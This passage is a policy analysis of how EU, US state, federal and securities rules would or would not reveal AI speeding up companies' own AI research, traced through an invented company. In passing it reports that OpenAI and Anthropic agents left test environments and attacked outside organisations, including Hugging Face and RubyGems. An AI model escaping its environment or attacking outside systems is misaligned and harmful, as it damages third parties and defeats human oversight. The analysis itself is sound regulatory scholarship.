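The AI Office does receive some information before a Model Report. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notice must include the estimated computing power and the estimation method. Companies plan runs of this size well in advance, so the notice should normally arrive before training ends and perhaps before it starts.

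A series of these notices would show how fast a company's training runs were growing, which is one of the things METR had to know before it could credit AI with the faster progress. The notices would not cover the computing power that agents use or how the company did its research. A company that never intended to sell a model could also argue that it owed no notice, for the same reasons that it owed no Model Report.

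Signatories of the Code must also give the Office their safety framework before release. They must assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and may develop or use it only if they find the risks acceptable. The Code suggests lighter evaluations at checkpoints, which a company could tie to the number of people with access or the computing power used to run the model. A company that followed this advice would have a record of when an internal model began doing large amounts of research. It wouldn't have to send the record to the Office at the time, but the Office could ask for it if the company later sold the model in Europe.

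### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that it had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models against theft, what access outside evaluators get, and how they monitor the use of models after release. The Commission did not write to every developer, because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

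In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic were among those sent questions, after their agents had left test environments and attacked outside organisations over the summer. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntarily provided documents insufficient. The Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had hit organisations in the EU.

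On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, these could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The companies' best defence is probably the exemption for testing. Lawyers quoted in October argued that it excludes both incidents from the Act because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This is plausible because Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, but the Commission must first show that the Act applies to the model.

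Whether the exemption applies may depend on what the companies were doing with the models at the time. If OpenAI's staff were already using the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack in their daily work, it was arguably in service, and the July testing did not come before deployment. If Anthropic's model was already on sale in the EU, the exemption doesn't apply to it. The exemption, in Article 2(8), also excludes testing in real-world conditions. Although the agents reached the real world, their escape doesn't fit that exclusion well, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory.

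For research speedups, a victory for the companies on testing would matter less than it might seem, because an exemption for tests doesn't cover the months in which researchers use a model after testing ends. A victory for the Commission would matter more, because it would confirm that the Office can investigate what happens inside a company before release. But none of the three subjects in the requests concerns AI's role in research, and even the question about monitoring, as Virkkunen described it, was about use by the public. The most promising subject is access for outside evaluators, because Anthropic would have to mention METR's work in a full answer.

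### Why a speedup is not a serious incident

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 and made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Code sets deadlines for a signatory's initial report, counted from when the signatory learns that its model was involved in the incident.

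| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A research speedup causes none of these harms by itself. The Act's definition of a serious incident begins with an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" (DLA Piper, 2025), and agents that double a company's research pace are working as intended. If one of them damaged a power grid, the company would have two days to report the damage but no duty to report its research pace.

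Companies also have some freedom to decide which incidents are reportable. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the attack was reportable but that future attacks may not be, while Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed nothing about an episode in May, when its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers disclosed that episode in September. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

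### Sharing evidence outside the EU

Article 78 requires the Commission, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. The Commission may exchange confidential information with the "regulatory authorities" of other countries only where necessary and under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. CAISI and the British AI Security Institute test models but don't regulate anyone, so it is unclear whether they would qualify even with such an agreement. The Commission might have to go through a regulator in the same government as the evaluator and negotiate permission to pass the material on.

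The rule also restricts individual experts, so a METR researcher appointed by the AI Office to evaluate a model under Article 92 could not take the company's figures to CAISI afterwards. METR might not qualify in any case, because the experts must be independent of AI developers and METR had free use of Anthropic's models during its assessment.

Article 78 could make it harder to track a speedup within the EU as well. It lets authorities request only the data they strictly need and requires them to delete it once it has served its purpose. But a figure from 2026 is most useful in 2028, when someone can compare it with a new one. To keep the earlier figure, the Office should state in its original request that it wants to follow changes over several years.

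Sharing information in the other direction could be easier, since New York's AI office could probably forward internal-use summaries to the EU AI Office. Companies can also give CAISI the same answers they send to Brussels, because Article 78 does not stop a company from sharing its own information. That would need no international agreement, but it would again be voluntary.

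## Proposals for a federal duty to report AI's role in research

No law now in force requires AI developers to tell a government how much AI has sped up their research. A framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, would come closer by requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The group published detailed terms for such a duty in August, and *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on the framework on 26 October.

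### Who would report, and what

The August terms are in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law. The law would cover any developer that has started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Because this threshold is based on spending, while the state laws use revenue, it would include a start-up that sells nothing. The blueprint also counts internal use as deployment, so a company could not avoid the duty by using its best model only internally.

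Each developer would report every quarter on how far it has automated its AI research, which the blueprint divides into four categories of work. The report would include:

- the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI work in each category
- the share of the AI's autonomous outputs that a person examined
- whether human review still meets a fixed test of meaningful oversight
- the company's own estimates, such as "researcher-equivalent hours", but only as a supplement

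The oversight test covers whether people can and do step in before AI output enters the wider research, and whether a supervisor has the time and information to check each action. A falling review rate is also an indirect sign that the work is speeding up. A supervisor with eight hours can spend 12 minutes on each of 40 outputs. If the agents start producing 400, the supervisor has just over a minute for each, or can properly check only one in ten.

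A developer would file quarterly reports and, between them, would have four business days to report a material shift in automation. The group adapted both duties from the reports that listed companies file with the SEC. The regulator would write the measurement rules and could catch gradual change with a cumulative trigger, such as a rise of ten percentage points in the agents' share of computing power since the last report.

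The blueprint doesn't specify who would receive the reports. One body, such as the Commerce Department, could run the scheme, or several agencies could share it. CAISI would advise on standards and thresholds but would not be guaranteed to read the reports. The Commerce Department's 2024 survey had the same problem, so a statute should name CAISI as having access.

A company would face penalties for knowingly false statements or for failing to keep the required records, though the blueprint sets no amounts. The regulator could not penalise a company for a mistake it found and corrected in good faith, or merely for disclosing something unwelcome. This only partly addresses Chan and colleagues' worry that companies will understate their automation for fear of intervention, because a truthful report could still lead the regulator to tighten the company's reporting duties or the next round of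 safety standards.

The strongest part of the blueprint is its plan for following up on reports. If a report looked odd, the regulator could examine the company or send an accredited private verifier with secure access to the company's internal records. Companies would pay verifiers through a fund that the regulator runs, and no verifier could get more than a fixed percentage of its revenue from one developer.

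The handful of companies covered should be able to afford compliance. Five full-time staff at $500,000 each would cost $2.5 million a year, which is 2.5% of the smallest training budget the scheme covers and a tiny fraction of what the leading developers spend. The burden is a greater concern if researchers have to do the work, because the people who understand these figures best may also be the ones doing safety research. That is a good reason to prefer automatic records.

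### Automation is not the same as speed

The blueprint would measure how much research AI does but not how much faster the research goes, which is a large gap. The group hopes the reports will help settle whether automation produces "runaway acceleration or a stalling loop". CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes disagreement on this question, with some observers seeing the start of a self-improvement feedback loop and others seeing AI tools fitting into work that people still drive.

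The share of a company's research computing power that AI agents use isn't enough to determine whether AI is speeding up its research. New York's proposed reports on the share of research AI performs would have the same limitation. If the agents' share of computing power rises from 10% to 40% in a year, they may have doubled the pace of research, or they may be running experiments that nobody needed.

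The blueprint would require every safety framework to address five risks, including automated AI research, and to set thresholds and responses for each. The government would decide whether those thresholds were adequate, so it could insist on a common definition and might then be able to compare OpenAI's answer with Anthropic's. But a company below its threshold would still not have to estimate its speedup.

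### Keeping the reports from rivals

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, saying it could accelerate other developers, and companies would surely object to federal reports for the same reason. Under the blueprint, the government would keep the reports confidential and secure, and exemptions to the Freedom of Information Act would protect trade secrets. Companies would publish summaries only for safety, evaluation and oversight work, and would keep the detailed records themselves unless an examiner needed them. A competitor that obtained a quarterly report would learn a rival's percentages, which would help it plan, but not which experiments had worked.

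The weak point is the aggregate report that the government would publish each year, because an average over so few companies reveals a lot about each one. If five companies report and agents use 30% of research computing power on average, a company at 50% can work out that its four rivals average 25%. If some rivals publish their own figures, it can narrow down the others' figures too. Publishing ranges, or publishing a year late, would fix most of this.

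A central file on all the leading developers would also attract foreign spies. Good security and asking only for details that evaluators will use would reduce this risk but not remove it.

### The task force under Jay Clayton

The administration is meanwhile developing its own arrangements, which began as voluntary testing and have become what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system. The White House had not published the rules by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models they covered. From what is known, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) infers that a company may have to limit its own staff's use of a new model while the government evaluates it.

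If that is right, the government would see a model before the model could speed up any research, which neither the state laws nor the EU Code ensures. But the government would be evaluating the model, and test scores are weak evidence about how a company works. Unpublished rules are also hard for anyone to build on. Americans for Responsible Innovation told Fortune that such a rulebook "doesn't work" if only tech companies know what is in it.

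On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force is to consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies. Trump had hosted AI executives at the White House the week before (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he will know the quarterly and four-day filing system that the blueprint copies.

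The force had formally adopted its charter by 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It started with a 120-day clock (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which would run out in mid-February 2027 if it began with the charter. The force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Neither this instruction nor the force's year-end deadline for hiring auditors would produce speedup data unless the force asks for it.

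A task force can't create a legal duty to report, but the President could impose one under the Defense Production Act, as Biden did, provided Congress extends section 705 beyond 11 December. In a May letter to the White House, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) recommended using the Act this way, but only for reports on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A survey on research automation would require a broader reading of "national defence".

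### Bills in Congress

On 25 June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have to report models' dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. They would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. Commerce would then have 48 hours to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and committee chairs.

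None of those three categories explicitly covers research automation, and Moran has described the bill as being for when "something goes wrong" with a powerful AI system, which doesn't fit a speedup. The category most likely to cover it is "dangerous capabilities", because Commerce would choose the models and set the thresholds, and it could decide that the ability to automate AI research counts. Commerce would have to consult developers first, with the aim of avoiding unnecessary burdens.

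Even then, the company would probably report only once, when a model crossed the threshold. Commerce would learn that the model could do research, but not how much research it was doing or how much time it saved. The company might file no further report in the following months, even as it put thousands of copies to work.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June, is much broader. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), one section of the 269-page draft would require developers of frontier models to disclose information about those models, and another would require a form of third-party audit. As with California's transparency reports, these disclosures needn't include anything about the company's own research. The draft has supporters in both parties, but the House Democratic Commission on AI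 came out against it within hours, and Transformer was sceptical of its chances in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that a Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The commission has long experience punishing deceptive claims, but it would need CAISI's help to recognise deceptive claims about the pace of research.

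Given the many partial bills, the Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for a single committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research. The committee could at least write one definition for everyone to use, but it would take time to set up, and its members would need the same technical help as the FTC.

### What would happen to the state reports

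As of early December 2026, the state laws still stand. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so Trump's December 2025 task force against state AI laws has to win in court. Congress has not passed a law overriding them, and none of the three serious bills that Hashim and colleagues counted would do so.

Pressure for a federal law to override state rules continues. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a Cato Institute commentary on a framework from Senator Cantwell, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law will do good only if it replaces the state rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September asking instead for a federal minimum that lets states go further.

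A complete federal override of state law would end the internal-use summaries that go to California and New York, along with New York's power to forward them to CAISI. An evaluator would lose little at first, because the summaries don't have to mention a speedup. The bigger loss would be the pending state bills that would produce more relevant evidence, such as Becker's bill in California, which would require monthly reports on computing power, and New York's RAISE Act 2.0, which would require quarterly reports on automation.

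Under the blueprint's narrower approach, a federal filing would satisfy a state requirement only if it covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. The quarterly automation report probably wouldn't replace the internal-use summary, which concerns catastrophic risk, and it wouldn't replace a monthly computing report either. Companies would then owe overlapping reports to two or three governments, which is the patchwork Londono complains about. The states could remove most of the duplication by accepting a copy of the federal form where it contains the information they require.

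### Metrics and how to collect them

Any of these laws would need precise measurements, and the proposals agree more than one might expect on what to measure. Chan and colleagues and Anthropic both include how computing power is divided, and two proposals from November 2026 build on that measure.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes starting with regular, externally audited reports on how a company divides its computing power between AI research, safety research and serving customers. His main aim is to let companies prove they have slowed down, and he has medium confidence in the argument. The same data would also help an evaluator detect a speedup.

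A week later Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how to collect the data:

1. The company logs every job on its chips in a database, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the user, the model, the data and the type of work (research, running models for customers, running models for staff, or monitoring).
2. It converts the different chips to a common unit.
3. It sorts the work into capabilities and everything else, and publishes the totals.

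Converting chip hours to computing power can greatly change research's share of the total. If a company uses a million hours on older chips to serve customers and 500,000 hours on chips four times as fast for research, research takes a third of the hours but two thirds of the computing power. For research speedups, the most useful entry in the log would be models that the company runs for its own staff, because it would include the agents' work. A log that only separated research from customer use would hide that work.

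Companies could distort these numbers. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't strong enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have a strong incentive to cheat. Lifland points to the simplest way to do so, which is to work on computers that nobody monitors. A company might also relabel capabilities research as safety research. With extra auditing measures, Dean and Larsen think they could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead auditors. If that means six percentage points, an auditor could easily distinguish a company that spends 66% of its computing power on capabilities from one that spends 20%, the two cases in their example, but might not be able to tell whether a rise from 20% to 26% in one quarter was real.

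Inconsistent definitions are harder to police than false entries. If a researcher approves each step that an agent proposes, one company may call the work autonomous and another may not, without either lying. The blueprint's penalties for knowingly false statements wouldn't apply. A regulator would have to define the terms and make companies recalculate old figures whenever a definition changed.

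### Whether the government could interpret the data

The most serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to interpret these numbers. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework for relying on metrics for recursive self-improvement that do not yet exist, and for reducing years of work to single sentences. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the discussion of auditing has run ahead of the science, because companies seldom make structured, standardised claims that could be proved wrong. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but companies' claims about research speed are no more standardised.

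METR's experience partly supports the objection. METR had far more data than any proposed form would supply, but it could not narrow its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration to less than a range of about 1.3 to 3. A government office that received one page of percentages would produce a worse estimate.

The reply is that waiting would make the problem harder, because researchers need data to test and improve a metric, and later evaluators will need a baseline. A standard form would also produce the checkable claims that Cotra finds missing. Officials might treat a crude number as precise and restrict a company because its agents' share went from 39% to 41%, so they should use early reports to question the company before using them to trigger any limits.

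The government would also need staff better able to interpret the reports. The blueprint proposes special hiring and pay authority and a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the think tank IFP, recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for automated research and on the technical capacity to verify claims. That would let CAISI draw on its British counterpart's expertise, though sharing companies' confidential figures across the border would require separate permission.

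### A model form

A useful quarterly form could be short. This one uses the computing shares and review rates from the blueprint and adds staffing, a measure of results and the company's own estimate.

| Field | What the company enters | What the evaluator learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff and computing power | Number of research staff, and total research computing power in a common unit | How much of an acceleration extra people and chips could explain |
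| 2. Division of computing power | Shares for training runs, experiments, internal agents, safety work and customers | Whether AI is taking over research or the company is just growing |
| 3. Human review | Share of agents' outputs that a person checked, and how the company chose them | Whether people still control the work, and when agents begin to outpace them |
| 4. Model scores | Results for the best released and unreleased models on a fixed set of tests, with the training computing power for each | How fast models are improving, and how much of that comes from better methods |
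| 5. Researchers' time | How a random sample of researchers divided one working week among coding, experiments and other tasks | How far a speedup in coding carries over to a researcher's whole output |
| 6. Speedup estimate | The company's best estimate, its range, baseline and method, and the share it credits to AI | What the company believes, in place of a bare statement that it is below a threshold |
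| 7. Forecast | Expected answers to fields 2, 4 and 6 in six months | Whether the company expects an acceleration, which later forms will confirm or contradict |
| 8. Changed definitions | Any definition that changed since the last form, with old figures recalculated | Whether two quarters are comparable |

Only field 5 should require much new data collection. Companies already plan and pay for the resources in fields 1 and 2, and they already test their own models. A company that has never made an estimate may leave field 6 blank, but it would have to say that it has never made one.

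Suppose that over a year a company's research staff grew by 10% and its computing power for experiments by 50%. By Redwood Research's rough rule, research should have gone 1.1^0.55 × 1.5^0.45, or about 1.26, times as fast as the year before. If the company's entry in field 4 indicates that methods improved twice as fast, a factor of about 1.6 (2/1.26) is left unexplained, and AI is the most likely cause. A company that wrote 1.1 in field 6 would need to explain the difference.

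## One research speedup traced through each regime

No government collects anything like this form. The regimes that do exist are easiest to compare by following one company through all of them. The company and its dates are invented:

- June 2026: the company decides to train a new model, the research model, with more than 10^26 operations. Training runs from September to January.
- 1 December 2026: it puts an older, weaker model on sale in the EU.
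- 1 February 2027: its staff start using the research model for their own work.
- 1 April 2027: its overall research pace has doubled.
- 1 September 2027: it releases a weaker model, trained separately with 5 × 10^25 operations. It never releases the research model.

The company is American and publicly traded, earns more than $500 million a year and has signed the EU Code. It uses one safety framework for the states and the EU, which sets the threshold for research automation at a doubling of the company's research pace. The company has committed to a risk assessment whenever it reaches the threshold, and has told investors that it might reach it. It sends its state summaries on the last day of each quarter. It complies with every law but discloses only the minimum required.

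The example generously assumes that the company knows its pace has doubled. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still thought the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3x to 3x.

### The federal rule, as if BIS had adopted it

BIS would have heard of the research model first. The company decided on the training run in June 2026, so it would have had to mention the run in its notice of 15 July, six and a half months before staff began using the model. In *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, Steptoe interprets the proposal as allowing a fairly general notice in no set format, so a one-sentence email would probably be enough. The company would give the details later, when it answered BIS's questions.

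The next notice after the doubling would be due two weeks later, on 15 April 2027. It could be almost empty, because the proposal in the Federal Register (2024) would let a company with nothing to add or change since its last report send "a simple notification to that effect". If the company had already reported its next large training run in January, it could truthfully write in April that nothing had changed, since it never had to report its research pace.

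BIS could check the answers better than any other recipient, using subpoenas, inspections and follow-up questions that must be answered within seven days. A company that failed to notify BIS could also face prosecution (Arnold & Porter, 2024). But this company has notified BIS on time, and an email reporting no changes gives an official no reason to ask about research speed.

### The three states

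The company would file a registration statement with New York and Illinois by 1 January 2027, listing its names, owners and contacts. The first internal-use summary after staff started using the model would go to all three states on 31 March, a day before the pace of research doubled. If the pace rose steadily from 1 February, it would be about 1.98 times the old pace by then, so the company could truthfully write that it had not reached its threshold.

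The summary of 30 June is the first that has to be different. The company has crossed its threshold and done the assessment it promised, so it has an assessment to summarise. It could write:

> In April our internal use of a frontier model reached our threshold for research automation. We assessed the resulting risk and consider it acceptable with our current safeguards.

An official who looked up the threshold would learn that the pace of research had at least doubled, but not whether it had increased 2.1-fold or 5-fold, or how much of the increase came from new chips. By then the company would have worked at double speed for three months and done research that would have taken about six months at the old pace.

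Leaving out the first sentence would be risky for the company, because all three states forbid materially misleading statements about how a company follows its own framework.

In California the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, through a portal described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cybersecurity staff may therefore be the first to open it, and the office has no clear way of passing it to CAISI. New York's office, DIGIT, could forward it the same day if someone asked. A company that had chosen to report to California only in March and September would also not have to mention the doubling there until 30 September. New York could have refused that schedule.

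Illinois is closer to California than to New York. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the summary goes to the state's emergency management agency, which may forward incident reports to the federal government, but the clause allowing this does not mention summaries. The Act requires a safety framework only from January 2028. In 2027, therefore, Illinois could not penalise the company for breaking its promise to assess the risk, and would get a useful summary only because the company had made that promise under the California and New York laws.

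The Illinois audit is the only outside check in the three states, but it would come late. The company must hire an auditor every year from 2028, but the Act sets no deadline within the year for finishing the audit, so the report could arrive in December 2028, 20 months after the doubling. The auditor checks compliance with the part of the Act that covers frameworks, transparency reports, summaries and misleading statements. That could include the June 2027 summary, but it is unclear whether a first audit would look back that far.

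The auditor can see unredacted material, though the company may forbid copying or taking notes. The state gets only a redacted report on whether the company substantially complied, and the Act still allows the redactions if the state asks for more. The auditor could therefore read the company's full estimate of its speedup without the state seeing the number.

### The European Union

The older model went on sale on 1 December 2026, so the company would normally owe the AI Office an updated Model Report by 1 June 2027, two months after the doubling. But it has a good reason not to send one, because the Code waives the update for an unchanged model, and all the changes were in another model, which has no Model Report.

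The next report is due on 1 September, with the release of the weaker model, though the AI Office could accept it as late as 22 September. The weaker model is too small to count as a frontier model in the American states, so releasing it does not require a transparency report there. It does exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, which covered all leading models in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

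The company would have to describe its plans for developing the September model further, including any use of other AI models. It could write that "other models will do engineering work", without naming the research model. The research model had reached the threshold for research automation, but the company could also correctly state that the September model had not.

The result would be different if the September model were a cut-down version of the research model. In the Code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues define a "model" to include the most advanced versions that contribute to its systemic risk, and versions with few or no safeguards. The company would therefore have a hard time leaving the research model out of the report. It is much less clear whether a smaller model counts as a version of a larger one when it was trained on the larger one's outputs, which is a common way to make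 smaller models.

The safety framework may be more revealing than the Model Report. Signatories must confirm it at least two weeks before a release and give the AI Office access within five business days, in this case by 25 August. The framework must include an estimate of when the company will exceed the highest risk tier that "any of their existing models" has reached, which seems to include unreleased models. If the company uses its research threshold as a tier for loss of control and a model crosses it, the company must then estimate when it will reach the next tier. An analyst comparing the old and new versions would see that some model had crossed the threshold. The company could argue that it confirmed its framework long ago and that the duty to keep it current has no fixed deadline. Its next compulsory review would then be due on 1 December 2027, a year after the older model went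 on sale.

Once the Office suspected something, it could ask for the records behind the company's risk decisions. It could also use the AI Act to ask for staffing and computing figures. The company would probably answer that the Act doesn't cover a model it uses only internally.

### Securities filings

The annual report for 2026, due around the start of March 2027, would come too early to mention a doubling. If the usual 40-day deadline still applies, the first-quarter report would be due on 10 May. The company had warned investors that it might reach its threshold, and leaving that warning unchanged after reaching it would risk a lawsuit. It would have to write at least something like "we have met our threshold for AI-accelerated research", but it would not need to give a figure or method.

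That sentence would reach the SEC seven weeks before the states received theirs, and CAISI could read it the same day as everyone else. SEC staff could ask the company to clarify its disclosure, and investors could sue if it were misleading.

### The five tests applied

The table gives the least that each regime would produce.

| Regime | Coverage: is the research model included? | Content: what must the company write? | Timing: first document after the doubling | Recipient | Follow-up |
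|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal rule, if adopted | Yes, from the planning of its training | That nothing has changed | 15 April 2027 (first notice of the model: 15 July 2026) | BIS, with no set route to CAISI | Strong: questions, subpoenas, inspections |
| California | Yes, through internal use | That it reached its threshold and accepts the risk | 30 June 2027 | Office of Emergency Services | Only a lawsuit |
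| New York | Yes, through internal use | The same as in California | 30 June 2027 | DIGIT, which may forward it to CAISI | Only a lawsuit |
| Illinois | Yes, through internal use | The same as in California | 30 June 2027 | Emergency management agency | A lawsuit, and an outside audit from 2028 |
| EU, update on the older model | No | Nothing, if the older model has not changed | 1 June 2027, or never | AI Office | Strong, but disputed for an internal model |
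| EU, September release | Only as an unnamed "other model" | That other models help with engineering | 1 September 2027 | AI Office | Strong, but disputed for an internal model |
| Securities filings | Yes, if it matters to investors | That it reached its threshold | 10 May 2027 | The SEC and the public | SEC questions, investor lawsuits |

No row would give an evaluator a measurement. The most informative rows, from the states and the securities filing, show the same fact, that the company has passed a threshold it set itself. If the company had measured 1.9 instead of 2, all four would contain a truthful statement that it had not reached the threshold.

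### If the framework has no threshold for research automation

The state results change most. The company must still describe how it manages the risk of internal use, so it will probably have some assessment to summarise. But it could write "we assessed whether our models could escape oversight and found the risk low", and send the same sentence on 31 March and 30 June. If New York forwarded this to CAISI, CAISI would not learn from it that research had sped up, and an Illinois auditor would not find that the company had broken any promise.

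The company would probably not make a statement to investors either, because it would have given no earlier warning about the threshold that needed correcting, and American securities law generally permits silence. It might still decide that investors needed to know if it expected to release its next product a year early.

In the EU, the company would lose the tier that might have revealed the research model, but little else would change. It must still assess loss of control and consider AI's ability to automate research as a source of risk. The September report would describe "other models" in just as little detail. The federal notice would also be the same, since it never depended on the company's thresholds.

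### If the company has not signed the EU Code

Only the EU results change. The company would not have to produce the June update or the September Model Report in the Code's form. It would still have to meet the AI Act's own duties, but not through the risk management process that, as CSET notes, the Code's signatories must carry out before a release or a significant update. Its own account of how it complied might include even less about its use of other models.

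This might not help the company for long, because the Commission may send it more requests for information, and officials can use them to ask for the agents' share of research computing power. The company could then disclose more than a signatory would, but later, and only if the Office asked for the right information.

### If the company releases the research model after all

Suppose the company releases the model on 1 December 2027. The federal and securities results would stay the same, because neither depended on the release. The three states would keep receiving their confidential summaries, and the company would also have to publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments of the research model. The public would learn from that report that the model had crossed the threshold, five months after state officials did. Releasing the model to a few outside customers would be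 enough to trigger the duty to publish under the California Legislature's definition of deployment.

The change is larger in the EU. The company would have to submit a Model Report on the research model, including how its own researchers had used it to develop other models. It could no longer argue that the model was purely internal, so the AI Office could demand records and test the model with much less risk of a legal challenge. But this would be ten months after staff started using the model and eight months after the company's research speed doubled. In those eight months, it would have done research that would have taken 16 months at the old speed.

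### Why the results differ

Most of the dates depend on what triggers the report. A rule triggered by training gives the government the earliest notice of the model, before anyone has used it or there is a speedup to report. A rule triggered by release covers whichever model the company sells, which in this example isn't the one behind the speedup. Internal use is the trigger closest to the speedup, and the states' three-month delay comes from their reporting schedule. A monthly summary would have reached the states by 30 April.

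Because the state laws specify a harm, a speedup appears in a summary only if the company has already decided that research automation could lead to a catastrophe. Removing one threshold from the company's framework therefore removes the speedup from all three summaries. The EU Code specifies research automation as a capability, so a company can't ignore it by leaving it out of its framework. But a speedup depends on how many copies of the model are running and how much researchers rely on them, as well as on what the model can do.

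The AI Office is the only direct recipient whose staff evaluate AI models. If a company told them it had "reached its threshold", they would ask which period it used as a baseline and how much its computing power had grown. Staff at an emergency management office might reasonably read the same sentence to mean that everything was under control. But in this example, the AI Office gets a report on the September model, while the emergency offices get the sentence about the research model.

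New York's DIGIT could help the AI Office know which model to ask about. If DIGIT counted the Office among the "other governmental entities" with which it may share summaries, it could send the June summary to Brussels two months before the September release.
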